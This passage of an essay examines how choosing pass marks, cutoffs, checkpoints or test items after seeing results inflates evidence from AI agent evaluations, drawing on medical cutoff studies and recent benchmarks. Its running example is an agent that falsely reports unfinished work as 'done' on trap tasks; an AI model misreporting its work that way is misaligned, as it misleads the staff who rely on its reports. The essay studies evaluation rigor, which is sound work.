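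The first premise comes from the philosophy of statistics. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) describes Deborah Mayo's account, in which a hypothesis passes a severe test when it would probably not have passed, or not as well, if it were false.

A likelihood ratio expresses the same idea as a number:

likelihood ratio of a pass = probability that a good system passes ÷ probability that a bad system passes

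Multiplying the odds that a system is good by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. For the good and bad agents of the last section, with true trap rates of 3% and 8%, the fixed 5% mark gives a ratio of 13.9, so even odds become about 14 to 1. If the mark always moves far enough, both agents pass every time, so the ratio is 1, as it is for a random gate, and even odds stay even. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reaches the same result for attacks on models. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, its failure on a model is no evidence of whether that model is safe.

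The second premise describes an extreme, since few teams would raise a 5% mark to 40%. Suppose that this team would have gone to 7% if necessary and no further. Its real rule was then "at most 14 failures" from the start, even though the written rule allowed ten. The table compares the three policies, with half of the candidates good and half bad:

| What the team does after a failure | Good agents that pass | Bad agents that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Share of passing agents that are good |
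|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the 5% mark | 96.0% | 6.9% | 13.9 | 93% |
| Raises it to 7% if that is enough | 99.9% | 36.0% | 2.8 | 74% |
| Raises it as far as necessary | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

In the middle row, a pass is still weak evidence in the agent's favour, but readers who believe the mark was fixed at 7% for good reasons can't tell which row applies. The team often can't tell either, because it never had to decide what it would do about 15 failures.

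The 12 failures are still informative. An agent with a true trap rate of 8% produces exactly 12 failures 6.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% does so 1.1% of the time. The result is therefore about six times as likely from the bad agent as from the good one, so starting from even odds, there is a 14% chance that the agent is the good one. The 95% upper bound on its true trap rate is about 9.5%, whichever pass mark is used. Readers can work this out if they are given the count, but if they are told only that the agent passed, they will conclude that it is probably the good one.

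The new mark doesn't reduce the harm either. If the agent's true rate is 6%, it produces 12 false "done" reports a day on the 200 trap-like tasks, two more than the staff can repair. Under the earlier cost rule, the agent then loses the developer $1,488 a day.

*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that knowing whether researchers formed a hypothesis before or after seeing the data doesn't directly show how severe the test was. Some steps taken afterwards, such as checking a statistical model's assumptions, make a test more severe. This is correct and fits the argument above, because the likelihood ratio depends on how the team's choice of pass mark varies with the results, not on when the team chose it. If a team has seen the results but would have chosen 5% whatever they were, its ratio is the same as that of a team that hasn't looked. The paper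 concludes that openness about the present test is enough to judge its severity. That seems too optimistic for a pass mark, since the final report contains the mark the team chose but not the marks it would have chosen after other results. A record that the team set the mark before the test is the simplest evidence that the results didn't influence it.

### Choosing the cutoff that separates best

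A cutoff gives the developer more freedom than a pass mark because it can lie between any two observed scores. Suppose the completeness score is a random number unrelated to the work. Traps and honest positives are then equally likely to score above any cutoff fixed in advance, so Youden's J, the difference between those two rates, has an expected value of zero.

Now the developer calculates J at every possible cutoff and keeps the highest value. According to *A novel nonparametric approach for estimating cut-offs in continuous risk indicators*, researchers in epidemiology, biomedicine and psychology often call the cutoff found in this way "optimal". Even with random scores, there is usually some cutoff above which the honest positives outnumber the traps by chance. With *n* items in each class, the expected maximum is approximately

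0.63 ÷ √(*n*/2)

The formula comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. For large *n*, the probability that a worthless score's highest J exceeds *x* ÷ √(*n*/2) is e<sup>−2*x*²</sup>. The area under this curve is 0.63, so the expected J is about 0.63 ÷ √(*n*/2), or 0.125 with 50 items in each class and 0.06 with 200. An exact count of all possible orderings gives 0.116 and 0.060. In the suite of 200 and 200, the best cutoff for random numbers clears an average of 12 more honest positives than traps. About 6% of random scores reach a J of at least 0.24 with 50 items per class, or 0.12 with 200.

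A bias of this size can make a useless score look slightly useful, but it cannot get a random score through the developer's gate, which requires a J of at least 85 points out of 100. It could change the decision on a useful score that is close to the required marks, because the results at that score's best-looking cutoff are also partly luck. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* found that, in samples of 100 people, such cutoffs overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points on average.

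The best cutoff is also uncertain. *Beyond Modified Transudates* tested an index for a viral disease in cats with a prespecified threshold of 7.54, which gave a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity (the share of negatives correctly identified) of 88.1%. A search through the same data found an "optimal" cutoff of 6.3 with identical results. When the researchers resampled the data 3,000 times, the middle 95% of the optimal cutoffs ran from 3.62 to 17.42. They call the search exploratory and say it does not retroactively validate 7.54. The evidence for 7.54 is its result in the prespecified test, which the search did not change.

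### Taking the best of ten checkpoints

A developer can also keep the threshold fixed and choose the system after seeing the results. Suppose a training run produces ten checkpoints, all with a true trap rate of 8%, and their errors are independent. On 200 traps, each checkpoint fails 16 times on average, with a standard deviation of 3.8. The best of the ten fails about 10.4 times on average, a measured trap rate of 5.2%.

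A single checkpoint of this kind meets the 5% mark 6.9% of the time, so the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.931<sup>10</sup>, or 51%. If all ten had a true rate of 3%, at least one would almost certainly pass. The likelihood ratio of "our best checkpoint passed" is therefore only about 2, compared with 13.9 for a checkpoint chosen before the test. The threshold is prespecified, but the developer has used the results to choose which system to apply it to, and this weakens the evidence for the same reason.

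The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the checkpoints' errors are unrelated. Checkpoints from one run tend to fail the same items, and if all ten failed exactly the same ones, picking the best would add no bias. Checkpoints also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real, but the developer cannot tell how much from the winning score alone.

### A stricter mark after the results

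Tightening the mark after seeing the results cannot cause a false clearance if the developer then rejects the agent, as when it sees nine failures and moves the mark from 5% to 4%. But a stricter mark can also make an agent look better than the evidence shows. Suppose an agent fails six traps, and the developer then tightens the mark to 3% and announces that the agent has met it. The pass at 5% is still good evidence, but the pass at 3% adds nothing to it, because the developer chose the strictest mark that the agent could meet.

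*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) documents a post hoc change to its own pass threshold. The benchmark tests language models on Australian clinical rules, such as who can receive a subsidised medicine. Before running any model, Epstein wrote a plan to test whether the leading model's accuracy was above or below 90%. The answer counts as settled only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies on one side of the threshold. In September 2026, after the results of 25 models were known, Epstein raised the threshold to 95%, arguing that one error in ten is too many for a rule that decides a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine.

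The change makes "models fail" easier to reach and "models pass" harder. Whether a stricter threshold is cautious depends on which verdict someone wants to use. Epstein discloses that a "fail" would justify continuing the project, so here the stricter threshold favours the author's interest. The change has not affected the verdict so far, because the leading model answered 127 of 137 questions correctly (92.7%), with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0% that contains both thresholds. But Epstein calculates that if two of those 127 answers turned out to be wrong, the interval would fall to between 85.3% and 94.9%. The verdict would then be "models fail" under the new threshold and still undecided under the old one.

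### Broken items

Suppose the developer rereads the 12 failed traps and finds that in three of them the work was complete, so "done" was the right answer. Without these three, the agent has nine failures in 197 traps, or 4.6%, and passes. The three items don't belong in the suite, and counting them as failures would be wrong.

But the team reread only the failures. The other 188 traps may include 20 in which the work is so obviously unfinished that no agent would be fooled. Removing those as well would leave nine failures in 177, or 5.1%, and the agent would fail. Gelman and Loken describe a similar choice in a study of political attitudes, where an effect became significant only after the researchers dropped two survey questions as unreliable. Their reason may have been sound, but they might not have looked for it if the effect had already been significant.

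Epstein's benchmark includes two kinds of repair. One answer key followed a 2017 article that a newer guideline had replaced. Epstein corrected the key from the guideline and rescored all 28 models, which moved each score by 0.7 points, up for some models and down for others. An earlier repair began with model answers that had been marked wrong. Many were correct but worded differently from the key, so Epstein made the questions multiple choice. After the main round of these changes, which covered nine questions, every model's score rose, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. Part of the rise corrects a real fault and part may come from the easier format, and Epstein says the two effects cannot be separated with the data.

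For the reporting agent, the team can ask whether they would have examined the same item and reached the same decision if the agent had passed that item. If not, the choice of items is post hoc, even though the 5% threshold did not change.

### Results from an earlier version

Suppose the team has seen version 1 fail 12 traps and sets a 7% mark for version 2, which nobody has tested. By the definition, the mark is prespecified for version 2. But if version 2 differs only slightly and is tested on the same traps, it will fail nearly the same ones, so the team can predict the result. A pass then gives little evidence that version 2 is acceptable. It does show that version 2 is not much worse than version 1, which is all a no-regression rule is meant to show. New traps would make the test more informative, because any luck version 1 had with the old set would not carry over.

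Published studies have similar grey areas. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) fixed its hypotheses and tests before the main run and recorded a digital fingerprint of the plan. But the only outside timestamp dates from after a preliminary probe and a multiple-choice test had produced their outputs, and the paper describes the rest of the record as self-attested. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses thresholds that were adopted by convention but formalised only after the second stage of data existed. The thresholds picked the right action in all three cases, which the paper presents only as a demonstration within its simulation. Two later cases, judged with the thresholds frozen, are better evidence.

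A single change can also be post hoc for one result and prespecified for another. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) relaxed a preliminary check to allow one tied pair after Claude Haiku 4.5 had produced one. The new rule was post hoc for that model's check but prespecified for the main evaluation, which had not begun. The researchers logged the change and applied the relaxed rule to 67 earlier cohorts, where it changed no other outcome.

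### A fixed quantile with an open reference group

A developer might commit in advance to "the best quarter of comparable agents" without listing which agents are comparable. With the 20 reference agents, the cutoff was 4.5%, so the candidate fails with a trap rate of 6%. After seeing this result, the team argues that the five best agents cost too much to be comparable. The cutoff then becomes the fourth-lowest trap rate among the remaining 15, which is 7.5%, and the candidate passes.

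The quantile never changed, but it determines a threshold only when the comparison group and the formula are also fixed. A rule is prespecified only if someone who has never seen the candidate's results could calculate the threshold from it. "The best quarter of comparable agents" doesn't meet this condition, because the team can still choose which agents count as comparable.

### When the exact value doesn't matter

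Some post-hoc thresholds do no harm because every reasonable alternative gives the same verdict. In the study of extreme toxicity scores, Zhou preregistered a range of quantiles from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.99 for the main presentation after seeing the data. Zhou calls the choice post hoc and reports that none of the six pairs of models met all the criteria at any of the five quantiles tested. Li and colleagues set a limit of 20% on edits that silently leave a test item unchanged, after observing rates between 0% and 83%, and found that limits of 5% and 10% led to the same broad conclusions.

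In other cases the value matters a great deal. *EverydayBench* (2026) tests agents on ordinary digital tasks and counts a task as passed if it scores at least 85% and no part of the work scores too low. At that cutoff, 31.72% of runs pass, compared with 53.86% at 75% and 7.38% at 95%. The ranking of the agents hardly changes between cutoffs of 75% and 90%. Someone who picked the cutoff after seeing the results could therefore make agents in general look capable or incapable, but would find it harder to change which of them came first.

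### Default cutoffs that understate a system

One objection to fixed thresholds is that an unsuitable one can make a good system look bad. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested safeguard models, which flag harmful prompts and responses, in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Such models usually flag a text if its harm score is at least 0.5. For ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, peaked at a cutoff of around 0.1 and fell at higher ones. Results at 0.5 may therefore seriously understate what these two models can do. A third model, Gemma-3-it 27B, performed about the same at almost any cutoff.

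The objection is right that nobody chose the default cutoff of 0.5 for these languages or this kind of harm, even though it is prespecified. That doesn't make the F1 at the best cutoff on the benchmark the right figure to report, because the same texts would be used both to choose the cutoff and to test it. With 13,830 prompts, the resulting bias is probably small. By the formula above, even a worthless score would gain only about 0.013 in J with 5,000 items per class. In a suite of 200, or in one small language subset, the bias is large enough to matter, so the developer should choose the cutoff on one set of items and measure the result on another.

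The right figure also depends on the question. If customers receive the safeguard with its cutoff set at 0.5, the relevant figure is its performance at 0.5. A researcher who wants to know how well the scores separate harmful from harmless texts can avoid choosing a cutoff by summarising performance over all cutoffs, as Tasawong and colleagues do in their main results. Comparisons need to treat every system the same way, because tuning one model's cutoff and leaving another's at the default favours the tuned model.

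### Setting a mark before seeing any data

A second objection is that nobody can choose a sensible threshold without data. A team with a new suite doesn't know whether 5% is trivial or impossible to meet. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) treats its suggested thresholds as starting points and advises developers to calibrate them by measuring the current system and tracing the consequences of its failures. Catapang also accepts that thresholds depend on the domain and context.

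None of this requires a post-hoc threshold. A threshold is post hoc only if the developer chooses it after seeing the results it will be applied to. The developer can still use the current system's results, a pilot with other agents, records of past incidents and estimates of harm. If none of these is available, the first run can serve as the pilot, and the developer can apply the resulting threshold to the next candidate on new items.

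The objection is harder to answer when the team finds a good reason for a new mark only after the agent has failed. The 5% came from a limit of ten false reports a day and an estimate of 200 trap-like tasks a day. Suppose that after the 12 failures somebody counts again and finds only 120 such tasks a day. The same limit now gives a mark of 8.3%, and an agent with a true trap rate of 6% would cause about seven false reports a day, which the staff can handle. The new mark is still post hoc, and the team should ask whether it would have recounted if the agent had passed. But the case for releasing the agent now depends on the figure of 120, which others can check by drawing their own sample of past tasks.

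## How large the inflation is

Medical tests such as depression questionnaires also need a cutoff, and medical researchers have long studied the effect of choosing it from the results. Ewald (2006) reported that choosing cutoffs post hoc introduced bias into diagnostic research. *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) examined how the bias arises, how large it is, and possible solutions. Later studies measured the bias by drawing samples from large databases of questionnaire scores.

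### Cutoffs chosen from small samples

One of these studies used a pooled database of 13,255 people who had completed the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale. The researchers treated the database as the whole population, in which the best cutoff was 11 points. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, chose the cutoff with the highest Youden's J in each sample, and compared the results with the population:

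| People per sample | Range of "optimal" cutoffs | Samples that chose 11 | Sensitivity overstated by | Specificity understated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 to 17 | 30% | 6.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 200 | 6 to 16 | 35% | 4.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 6 to 14 | 53% | 1.8 points | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 8 to 13 | 71% | 1.4 points | 1.0 points |

Together, the two errors made the average J 5.2 points too high with 100 people and 0.4 points too high with 1,000. The error in sensitivity is larger, probably because sensitivity depended only on the minority of people who were depressed. If one person in ten was depressed, a sample of 100 contained only about ten cases. At that rate, it would take a sample of 2,000 people to match the 200 honest positives in the developer's suite, so the bottom row is a better guide to the suite than the row for 200.

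The bias comes from searching for the best cutoff in a small sample. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, a similar study of a nine-question depression scale, found that the samples gave about the same accuracy as the full population when the cutoff stayed fixed. The best cutoff varied widely among samples from the same population, which challenges a common conclusion from small studies that different groups of patients need different cutoffs. A developer who finds a best cutoff of 0.78 on 50 database tasks and 0.86 on 50 web tasks may be seeing the same kind of noise.

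In the running example, suppose the completeness scores of traps and honest positives follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the best possible cutoff has a true J of 85 points. If the developer picks the cutoff with the highest measured J on 200 items of each kind, that J will be about two points higher than the cutoff's true J on average. With 50 items of each kind, the difference is about five points.

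Authors can also introduce bias by choosing which cutoffs to report. In a conference abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), Levis compared published results for the nine-question scale with the original data from 13 studies. Eleven of the 13 had published accuracy at the standard cutoff of 10, but only three to six had at any other. Sensitivities from the published results and the full data were similar at 10 but differed by 5% to 15% at the other cutoffs, because authors tended to report cutoffs near the one that worked best in their own sample.

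### False significance

Cancer researchers often ask whether a tumour marker, such as the level of a protein, predicts survival. Many have used the minimum P-value method, in which they try each observed value of the marker as a cutoff, compare the survival of patients above and below it, and keep the cutoff with the lowest P-value. A P-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the marker were unrelated to survival, and researchers usually call a result significant when its P-value is below 0.05.

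Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) described the problems with this method in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*, and Altman (1998) summarised them in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, a letter to the *British Journal of Cancer*. With this method, about 40% of worthless markers appear significant, instead of the nominal 5%, and a reported P-value of 0.002 is only as strong as a genuine 0.05. In a quick look through a few recent issues of the journal, Altman found three studies that had used the method or probably had. In one, the P-values for two breast cancer markers rose from 0.0224 and 0.0028 to 0.29 and 0.06 after correction. In another, a melanoma marker remained significant, with a corrected P-value below 0.025.

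In *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher tested the method on data from 109 breast cancer patients. The marker was the share of tumour cells that were copying their DNA. The method chose a cutoff of 10.7%, with a P-value of 0.007, and patients above the cutoff had 2.4 times the risk of those below it. Correcting for the search raised the P-value to 0.123. They then assigned the marker values to patients at random, which removed any real relationship, and repeated the search. In 100 reshuffles, the best cutoff was significant 44 times.

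They also simulated 1,000 groups of 100 patients for each strength of the true effect, to see how often a 95% confidence interval calculated at the chosen cutoff contained that effect. With no effect, it did so only 59.5% of the time. The figure was 75.2% when patients above the true cutoff had 1.35 times the risk, 94.4% at 1.65 times and 98.0% at twice the risk. Searching for a cutoff therefore distorted the results most when the marker was weak or useless. Developers have most reason to doubt a searched cutoff when there is little other evidence that the score works.

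### Searching through 20 candidates

Developers also search through candidates. *ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026) simulates this search for researchers who cannot share a dataset and want to release a substitute, such as synthetic data. A substitute is valid if models developed on it stay within set limits when tested on the real target data. Each of the 5,000 trials had three requirements and 20 substitutes, all of them invalid.

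The simplest rule, which accepted any substitute whose observed results were within the limits, accepted at least one invalid substitute in all 5,000 trials. A rule that required statistical evidence for each substitute separately, without correcting for the number of candidates, still did so in 44.0% of trials.

In each trial of a second experiment, a search picked the substitute with the strongest evidence in its favour, and the researchers tested it in two ways. When they tested it on the data used in the search, they wrongly accepted it in 2,173 of 5,000 trials (43.46%). When they tested it on fresh data, they wrongly accepted it in 154 trials (3.08%). The selection method and statistical test were the same in both cases, so reusing the data made a false acceptance about 14 times as likely.

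The 100% figure sounds worse than it is, because it depends on how bad the candidates are. Mahato and Dhungana repeated the comparison with three other kinds of data, in which each invalid substitute lay exactly at the limit on one requirement. The simple rule accepted at least one invalid substitute in 98.5%, 98.7% and 70.3% of trials. The rate was lowest for candidates with correlated errors, because searching among them gives fewer chances of a lucky result. Accepting a candidate exactly at the limit also does less harm than accepting one far beyond it.

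The same calculation for the reporting agent shows how quickly the risk falls. Suppose a developer tests 20 agents with the same true trap rate and independent errors, and releases the best one if it fails at most ten of the 200 traps:

| True trap rate of all 20 agents | Chance that a given agent passes | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58.3% | over 99.9% |
| 8% | 6.9% | 76% |
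| 10% | 0.8% | 15% |

If 20 agents each have a true rate of 5%, there is a 41% chance that at least one passes under the stricter confidence rule, close to the 44.0% in the simulation. These figures apply to a pool with no good candidates. If some of the 20 were good, the search would often find one, and the developer would be misled less often.

### A question bank cleaned with one model

A developer can also use results to decide which items stay in a suite. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured the effect of this on 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges. A model should need the question to find the right answer, but in some items it can rule out the wrong options without the question because they are recognisably bad law. Given only the four options, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right one 38.3% of the time, compared with 25%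 for guessing.

Ovcharov showed Haiku each set of options in eight random orders and removed the item if it was right at least five times. This left 8,128 items, on which Haiku scored 20.4% without the question. By that measure the bank was clean. Ovcharov then gave the same options to 18 other models. Some models favour a particular position, such as the first option, so the table also shows the score that each model's habit alone would produce:

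| Model | Score without the question | Score expected from habit | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (used for cleaning) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

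The other 12 models scored between 22.5% and 26.7%, within 1.6 points of what their preferences for certain answer letters would produce. Llama answered "A" on 92% of the items, which explains its otherwise suspicious score.

Haiku's 20.4% is too low even for a clean question bank. The cleaning removed items on which Haiku's preferred option was right and kept those on which it was wrong, so Haiku scored lower than its habit of choosing those options would normally produce. The score therefore partly reflects the selection and is weak evidence of whether another model can still guess the answers.

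This selection explains only part of the gap between Haiku and GPT-5.6, because GPT-5.6 is also the stronger model. GPT-5.6 scored 78.9% on a sample of the removed items, which implies about 60% on the whole bank before cleaning. Cleaning reduced its lead over guessing from about 35 points to 26.5 and eliminated Haiku's. The filter found real faults but left most of those that a stronger model could use.

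Memorisation could also explain the result, because the bank has been public since July 2024. Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. Neither was better at answering those items without the question, so memorisation is probably not the explanation.

The reporting agent's traps could have a similar fault. An agent might be able to tell from the task description alone that the work is unfinished. Even if the developer tests for this with one model and removes the traps it can guess, a more capable agent may guess many of the others. Its trap rate would overstate how well it checks the files.

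### Test sets that survived heavy reuse

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same public test sets for years, but the largest study of whether such reuse inflates results found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) analysed 120 competitions on Kaggle, a platform where teams compete to build the most accurate model. During a competition, teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on one test set. A second test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. If teams had overfitted the first set, their scores should have fallen on the second.

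*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls this result a deep surprise. It also cites work on ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled images, in which researchers collected new images and retested existing models on them. The models ranked in almost the same order as before, despite heavy reuse of the original test set.

A more recent study, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), looked at software that tries many settings for a learning algorithm and keeps those that do best on validation data. It checked the chosen settings on separate test data. Most runs showed no overtuning, meaning harm from fitting the settings too closely to the validation results, but about 40% showed some.

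Reuse can cause serious overfitting under other conditions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) simulated an analyst who used a holdout set (data kept back for testing) to measure how each variable was related to the answer. The analyst then tested the final classifier on the same set, and its measured accuracy was too high. Cross-validation would not have solved the problem, because the same data would still have been used both to choose the variables and to test the classifier.

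### Why a small internal suite is more exposed

The results from Kaggle and ImageNet are good evidence that reusing a test set need not ruin it. They should reassure a developer who compares successive versions of a model on a large, fixed suite. But a suite of 200 traps whose pass mark the team can change differs from these cases in several ways.

The most obvious difference is the size of the test set. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that machine-learning test sets usually contain at least ten thousand items. Suppose 20 agents all have a true trap rate of 5% and make independent errors. On 10,000 traps, the lowest measured rate will average about 4.6%. On 200 traps, it will average about 2.4%, less than half the true rate.

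The team also learns more from each test than a Kaggle competitor, who gets only a score. The agent's developers can read every trap it failed and write an instruction for each one. Their test may be easier to overfit, too, because the reporting agent has only two possible answers. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites theoretical work showing that a reused test set is harder to overfit when the task has many classes.

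A ranking is also less sensitive to inflation than a pass mark. If every score is three points too high, the order stays the same, but the same error can decide whether an agent passes, even if it is the best one available. The finding that models kept their order on new ImageNet images therefore doesn't show that their original scores were accurate enough for a fixed pass mark.

Kaggle competitors can't change the rules either. They know that an unseen test set will decide the result, which gives them a reason not to rely on lucky scores. Inside a company, the same team may build the agent, choose the traps, set the pass threshold and report the result, and a schedule may depend on the agent passing.

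Collecting more data does not fix the error caused by moving the pass mark after seeing the results. With 10,000 traps, an agent with a true trap rate of 6% would almost always score between 5.5% and 6.5%. It would nearly always fail the 5% mark, then nearly always pass if the team raised the mark to 7%. The Kaggle study could not have detected this error because those competitions had no pass mark.

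### How often developers move the mark

None of these studies measures how often AI developers change an internal pass mark after seeing the results. The simulations show only how much a search can mislead a developer who runs one, and in the resampling studies the researchers ran the searches themselves.

The nearest figures come from medicine. *The prognostic utility of pre‐treatment neutrophil‐to‐lymphocyte‐ratio (NLR) in colorectal cancer* reviewed studies of a blood measurement as a predictor of survival. About half of the studies used the cutoff that gave the lowest P-value, and those cutoffs ranged from 1.975 to 5.62. Most of the others used a previously published value or the median of their patients. The review covers one marker in one disease, and the researchers had different incentives from an AI company, so its figures can't serve as an estimate for AI pass thresholds.

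Even in medicine, it is hard to count how often cutoffs are chosen after seeing the results. Altman suspected that many papers had used the minimum P-value method without saying so, because authors often don't explain how they chose a cutoff. The practice is even harder to see in internal AI gates, since companies rarely publish their earlier pass marks. A company could estimate the rate from its own records by comparing the date of each change to a pass mark with the date of the latest test result. If most changes followed a failure and made the gate easier to pass, that would be strong evidence of a problem.

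## Statistical safeguards

A developer can prevent most of this inflation by using one set of results to choose a threshold and a separate set to test it. If it can't do that, it can still try many thresholds or look at the results repeatedly, as long as it requires stronger evidence. Both approaches require extra data, from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands of labelled models.

### A confirmation set used once

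The simplest safeguard is a confirmation set, a group of items the developer sets aside before anyone has seen results on them. The developer tunes only on the remaining items, fixes the agent, the cutoff, the pass marks and the grading, then runs the confirmation set once and accepts the result. None of these choices could have depended on the confirmation results, so the ordinary binomial bound holds without correction. In the ProxyGuard simulation, using fresh data reduced false acceptances from 43% to 3%.

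The bound assumes that the items are independent, that they come from the kind of task the developer wants to make a claim about, and that the candidate was not changed in response to earlier results on them. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that a sample stops being fresh once someone uses its results to change the candidate, so the changed candidate needs new items. Lonkar therefore wants a log of which items each candidate has taken and whether the results reached whoever builds the candidates.

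Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, used confirmation sets to check a readiness score for agents in healthcare and finance. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, whose software computes the score. The study tested 12 configurations, each combining a domain, a model, and either weak or strong instructions and safeguards. Each configuration was scored on 25 development turns, and whether it passed then depended only on ten held-out turns with different traps.

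Eight configurations failed the separate test, including two that the development score had rated "ready with caveats". Those two used the weakest model with strong instructions, a combination that failed on 52% of turns in a larger run of 10,000 turns.

A confirmation set of ten turns is enough to catch an agent that fails half the time, but not one that fails much less often. An agent with no failures in ten independent turns could still have a true failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If the rule allows no failures, an agent that fails one turn in ten passes 35% of the time. A pass is therefore weak evidence that an agent meets a 5% limit. Showing that with the same confidence takes at least 59 turns without a failure.

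### Choosing the threshold inside each fold

A developer with few items may not want to set any aside for testing. Nested cross-validation lets it use every item both to choose a cutoff and to test one. Suppose the developer divides its 200 traps and 200 honest positives into five folds, with 40 of each kind in every fold. It picks the best cutoff on four folds, counts the errors at that cutoff on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has served as the test. The pooled errors give a nearly unbiased estimate of the error rate, because no item is used to test a cutoff it helped to choose.

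The five-fold cross-validation estimate applies to the procedure for choosing a cutoff, not to any particular cutoff, because each fold may produce a different one. The folds also share most of their data, so the exact binomial bound doesn't apply. For both reasons, the method is better suited to development than to a final verdict.

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, evaluated their company's detector of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads. They combined 16 public benchmarks, with 12,111 samples in total, and split the data into five folds. They held out each fold in turn, trained the detector on 85% of the remaining data, and used the other 15% to decide when to stop training and to pick the threshold with the best F1 score. The paper describes the five thresholds (0.65, 0.20, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.55) as tightly clustered, although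 they cover nearly half the scale. However, the F1 scores on the held-out folds were all between 98.48% and 98.68%, which suggests that the exact threshold hardly matters for this detector.

Goehausen and Sousa applied one threshold to all 16 benchmarks, chosen so that the detector flags at most 1% of harmless texts. A separate threshold for each benchmark would have made the results look better, but a live system couldn't use those thresholds because it can't determine which benchmark a text resembles.

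Goehausen and Sousa give two accounts of how they set the detector's single threshold. In one, they searched over the predictions for the held-out folds. In the other, they used the 15% slices. If the first account is right, the headline F1 is calculated from the same predictions that were used to set the threshold, though the bias is probably small with 12,111 samples and one threshold. For comparisons with competitors, they reset the threshold on each benchmark to match the competitor's false-positive rate. They acknowledge that this is double-dipping and slightly overstates the detector's F1.

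One of the paper's checks for leaked data cannot detect a leak. It shuffles the correct labels and confirms that the detector's existing predictions then do no better than chance, which would be true even if the detector had memorised every test item. The check would be informative only if it shuffled the labels before training. The paper mentions such a version but leaves it out of the routine checks.

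Related items must stay in the same fold. If the 200 traps come from 40 templates, a random split puts variants of the same trap on both sides, so the cutoff is chosen using near-copies of test items. *Gate AI* splits the data by individual row for its headline results and, as a separate check, uses a split that keeps near-duplicates together.

### Testing a shortlist of thresholds

Sometimes a developer wants to choose a cutoff and certify it on the same items. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, make this possible by treating the choice as a set of hypothesis tests:

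1. The developer lists the cutoffs it might use before it sees the results.
2. For each cutoff, it tests the hypothesis that the true trap rate is above the limit. The P-value is the probability of so few failures if the rate were exactly at the limit.
3. It keeps the cutoffs whose P-values are low enough after a correction for the length of the list. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of cutoffs.
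4. It uses any cutoff that it kept, or none if all of them failed.

With a permitted error of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every cutoff on the final list meets the limit. The developer can therefore use the same data to pick the cutoff with the highest honest-positive rate. The guarantee holds if the items are drawn independently from one distribution, regardless of how the agent works or how its scores are distributed.

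When the list of cutoffs is short, the correction lowers the number of allowed failures only a little. With 200 traps and a 5% limit, a single cutoff fixed in advance can have at most four failures. If the list has five cutoffs, each can have at most three, and if it has ten, each can have at most two.

Fixed-sequence testing lets a developer test several cutoffs without dividing the 5% error rate among them. The developer starts with the strictest cutoff, tests each one at the full 5%, and stops at the first that fails. The procedure can certify a bad cutoff only if the first bad one it reaches passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The order of the cutoffs must not depend on the results. If a strict cutoff fails by bad luck, the developer never tests the later ones.

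Pollanen applies the same principle to the gate itself. The certificate gives a lower bound on deployment precision, the share of cleared models that are acceptable. The developer first fixes a shortlist of *J* gates. It then runs models already labelled acceptable or unacceptable through each gate, and calculates exact binomial bounds on the two rates: *U*, an upper bound on the share of unacceptable models that pass, and *L*, a lower bound on the share of acceptable models that pass. With Ω unacceptable models for every acceptable one,

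precision ≥ *L* ÷ (*L* + Ω*U*)

Each bound fails with probability at most δ/(2*J*), so all of them hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The developer can therefore choose any gate whose bound meets the target.

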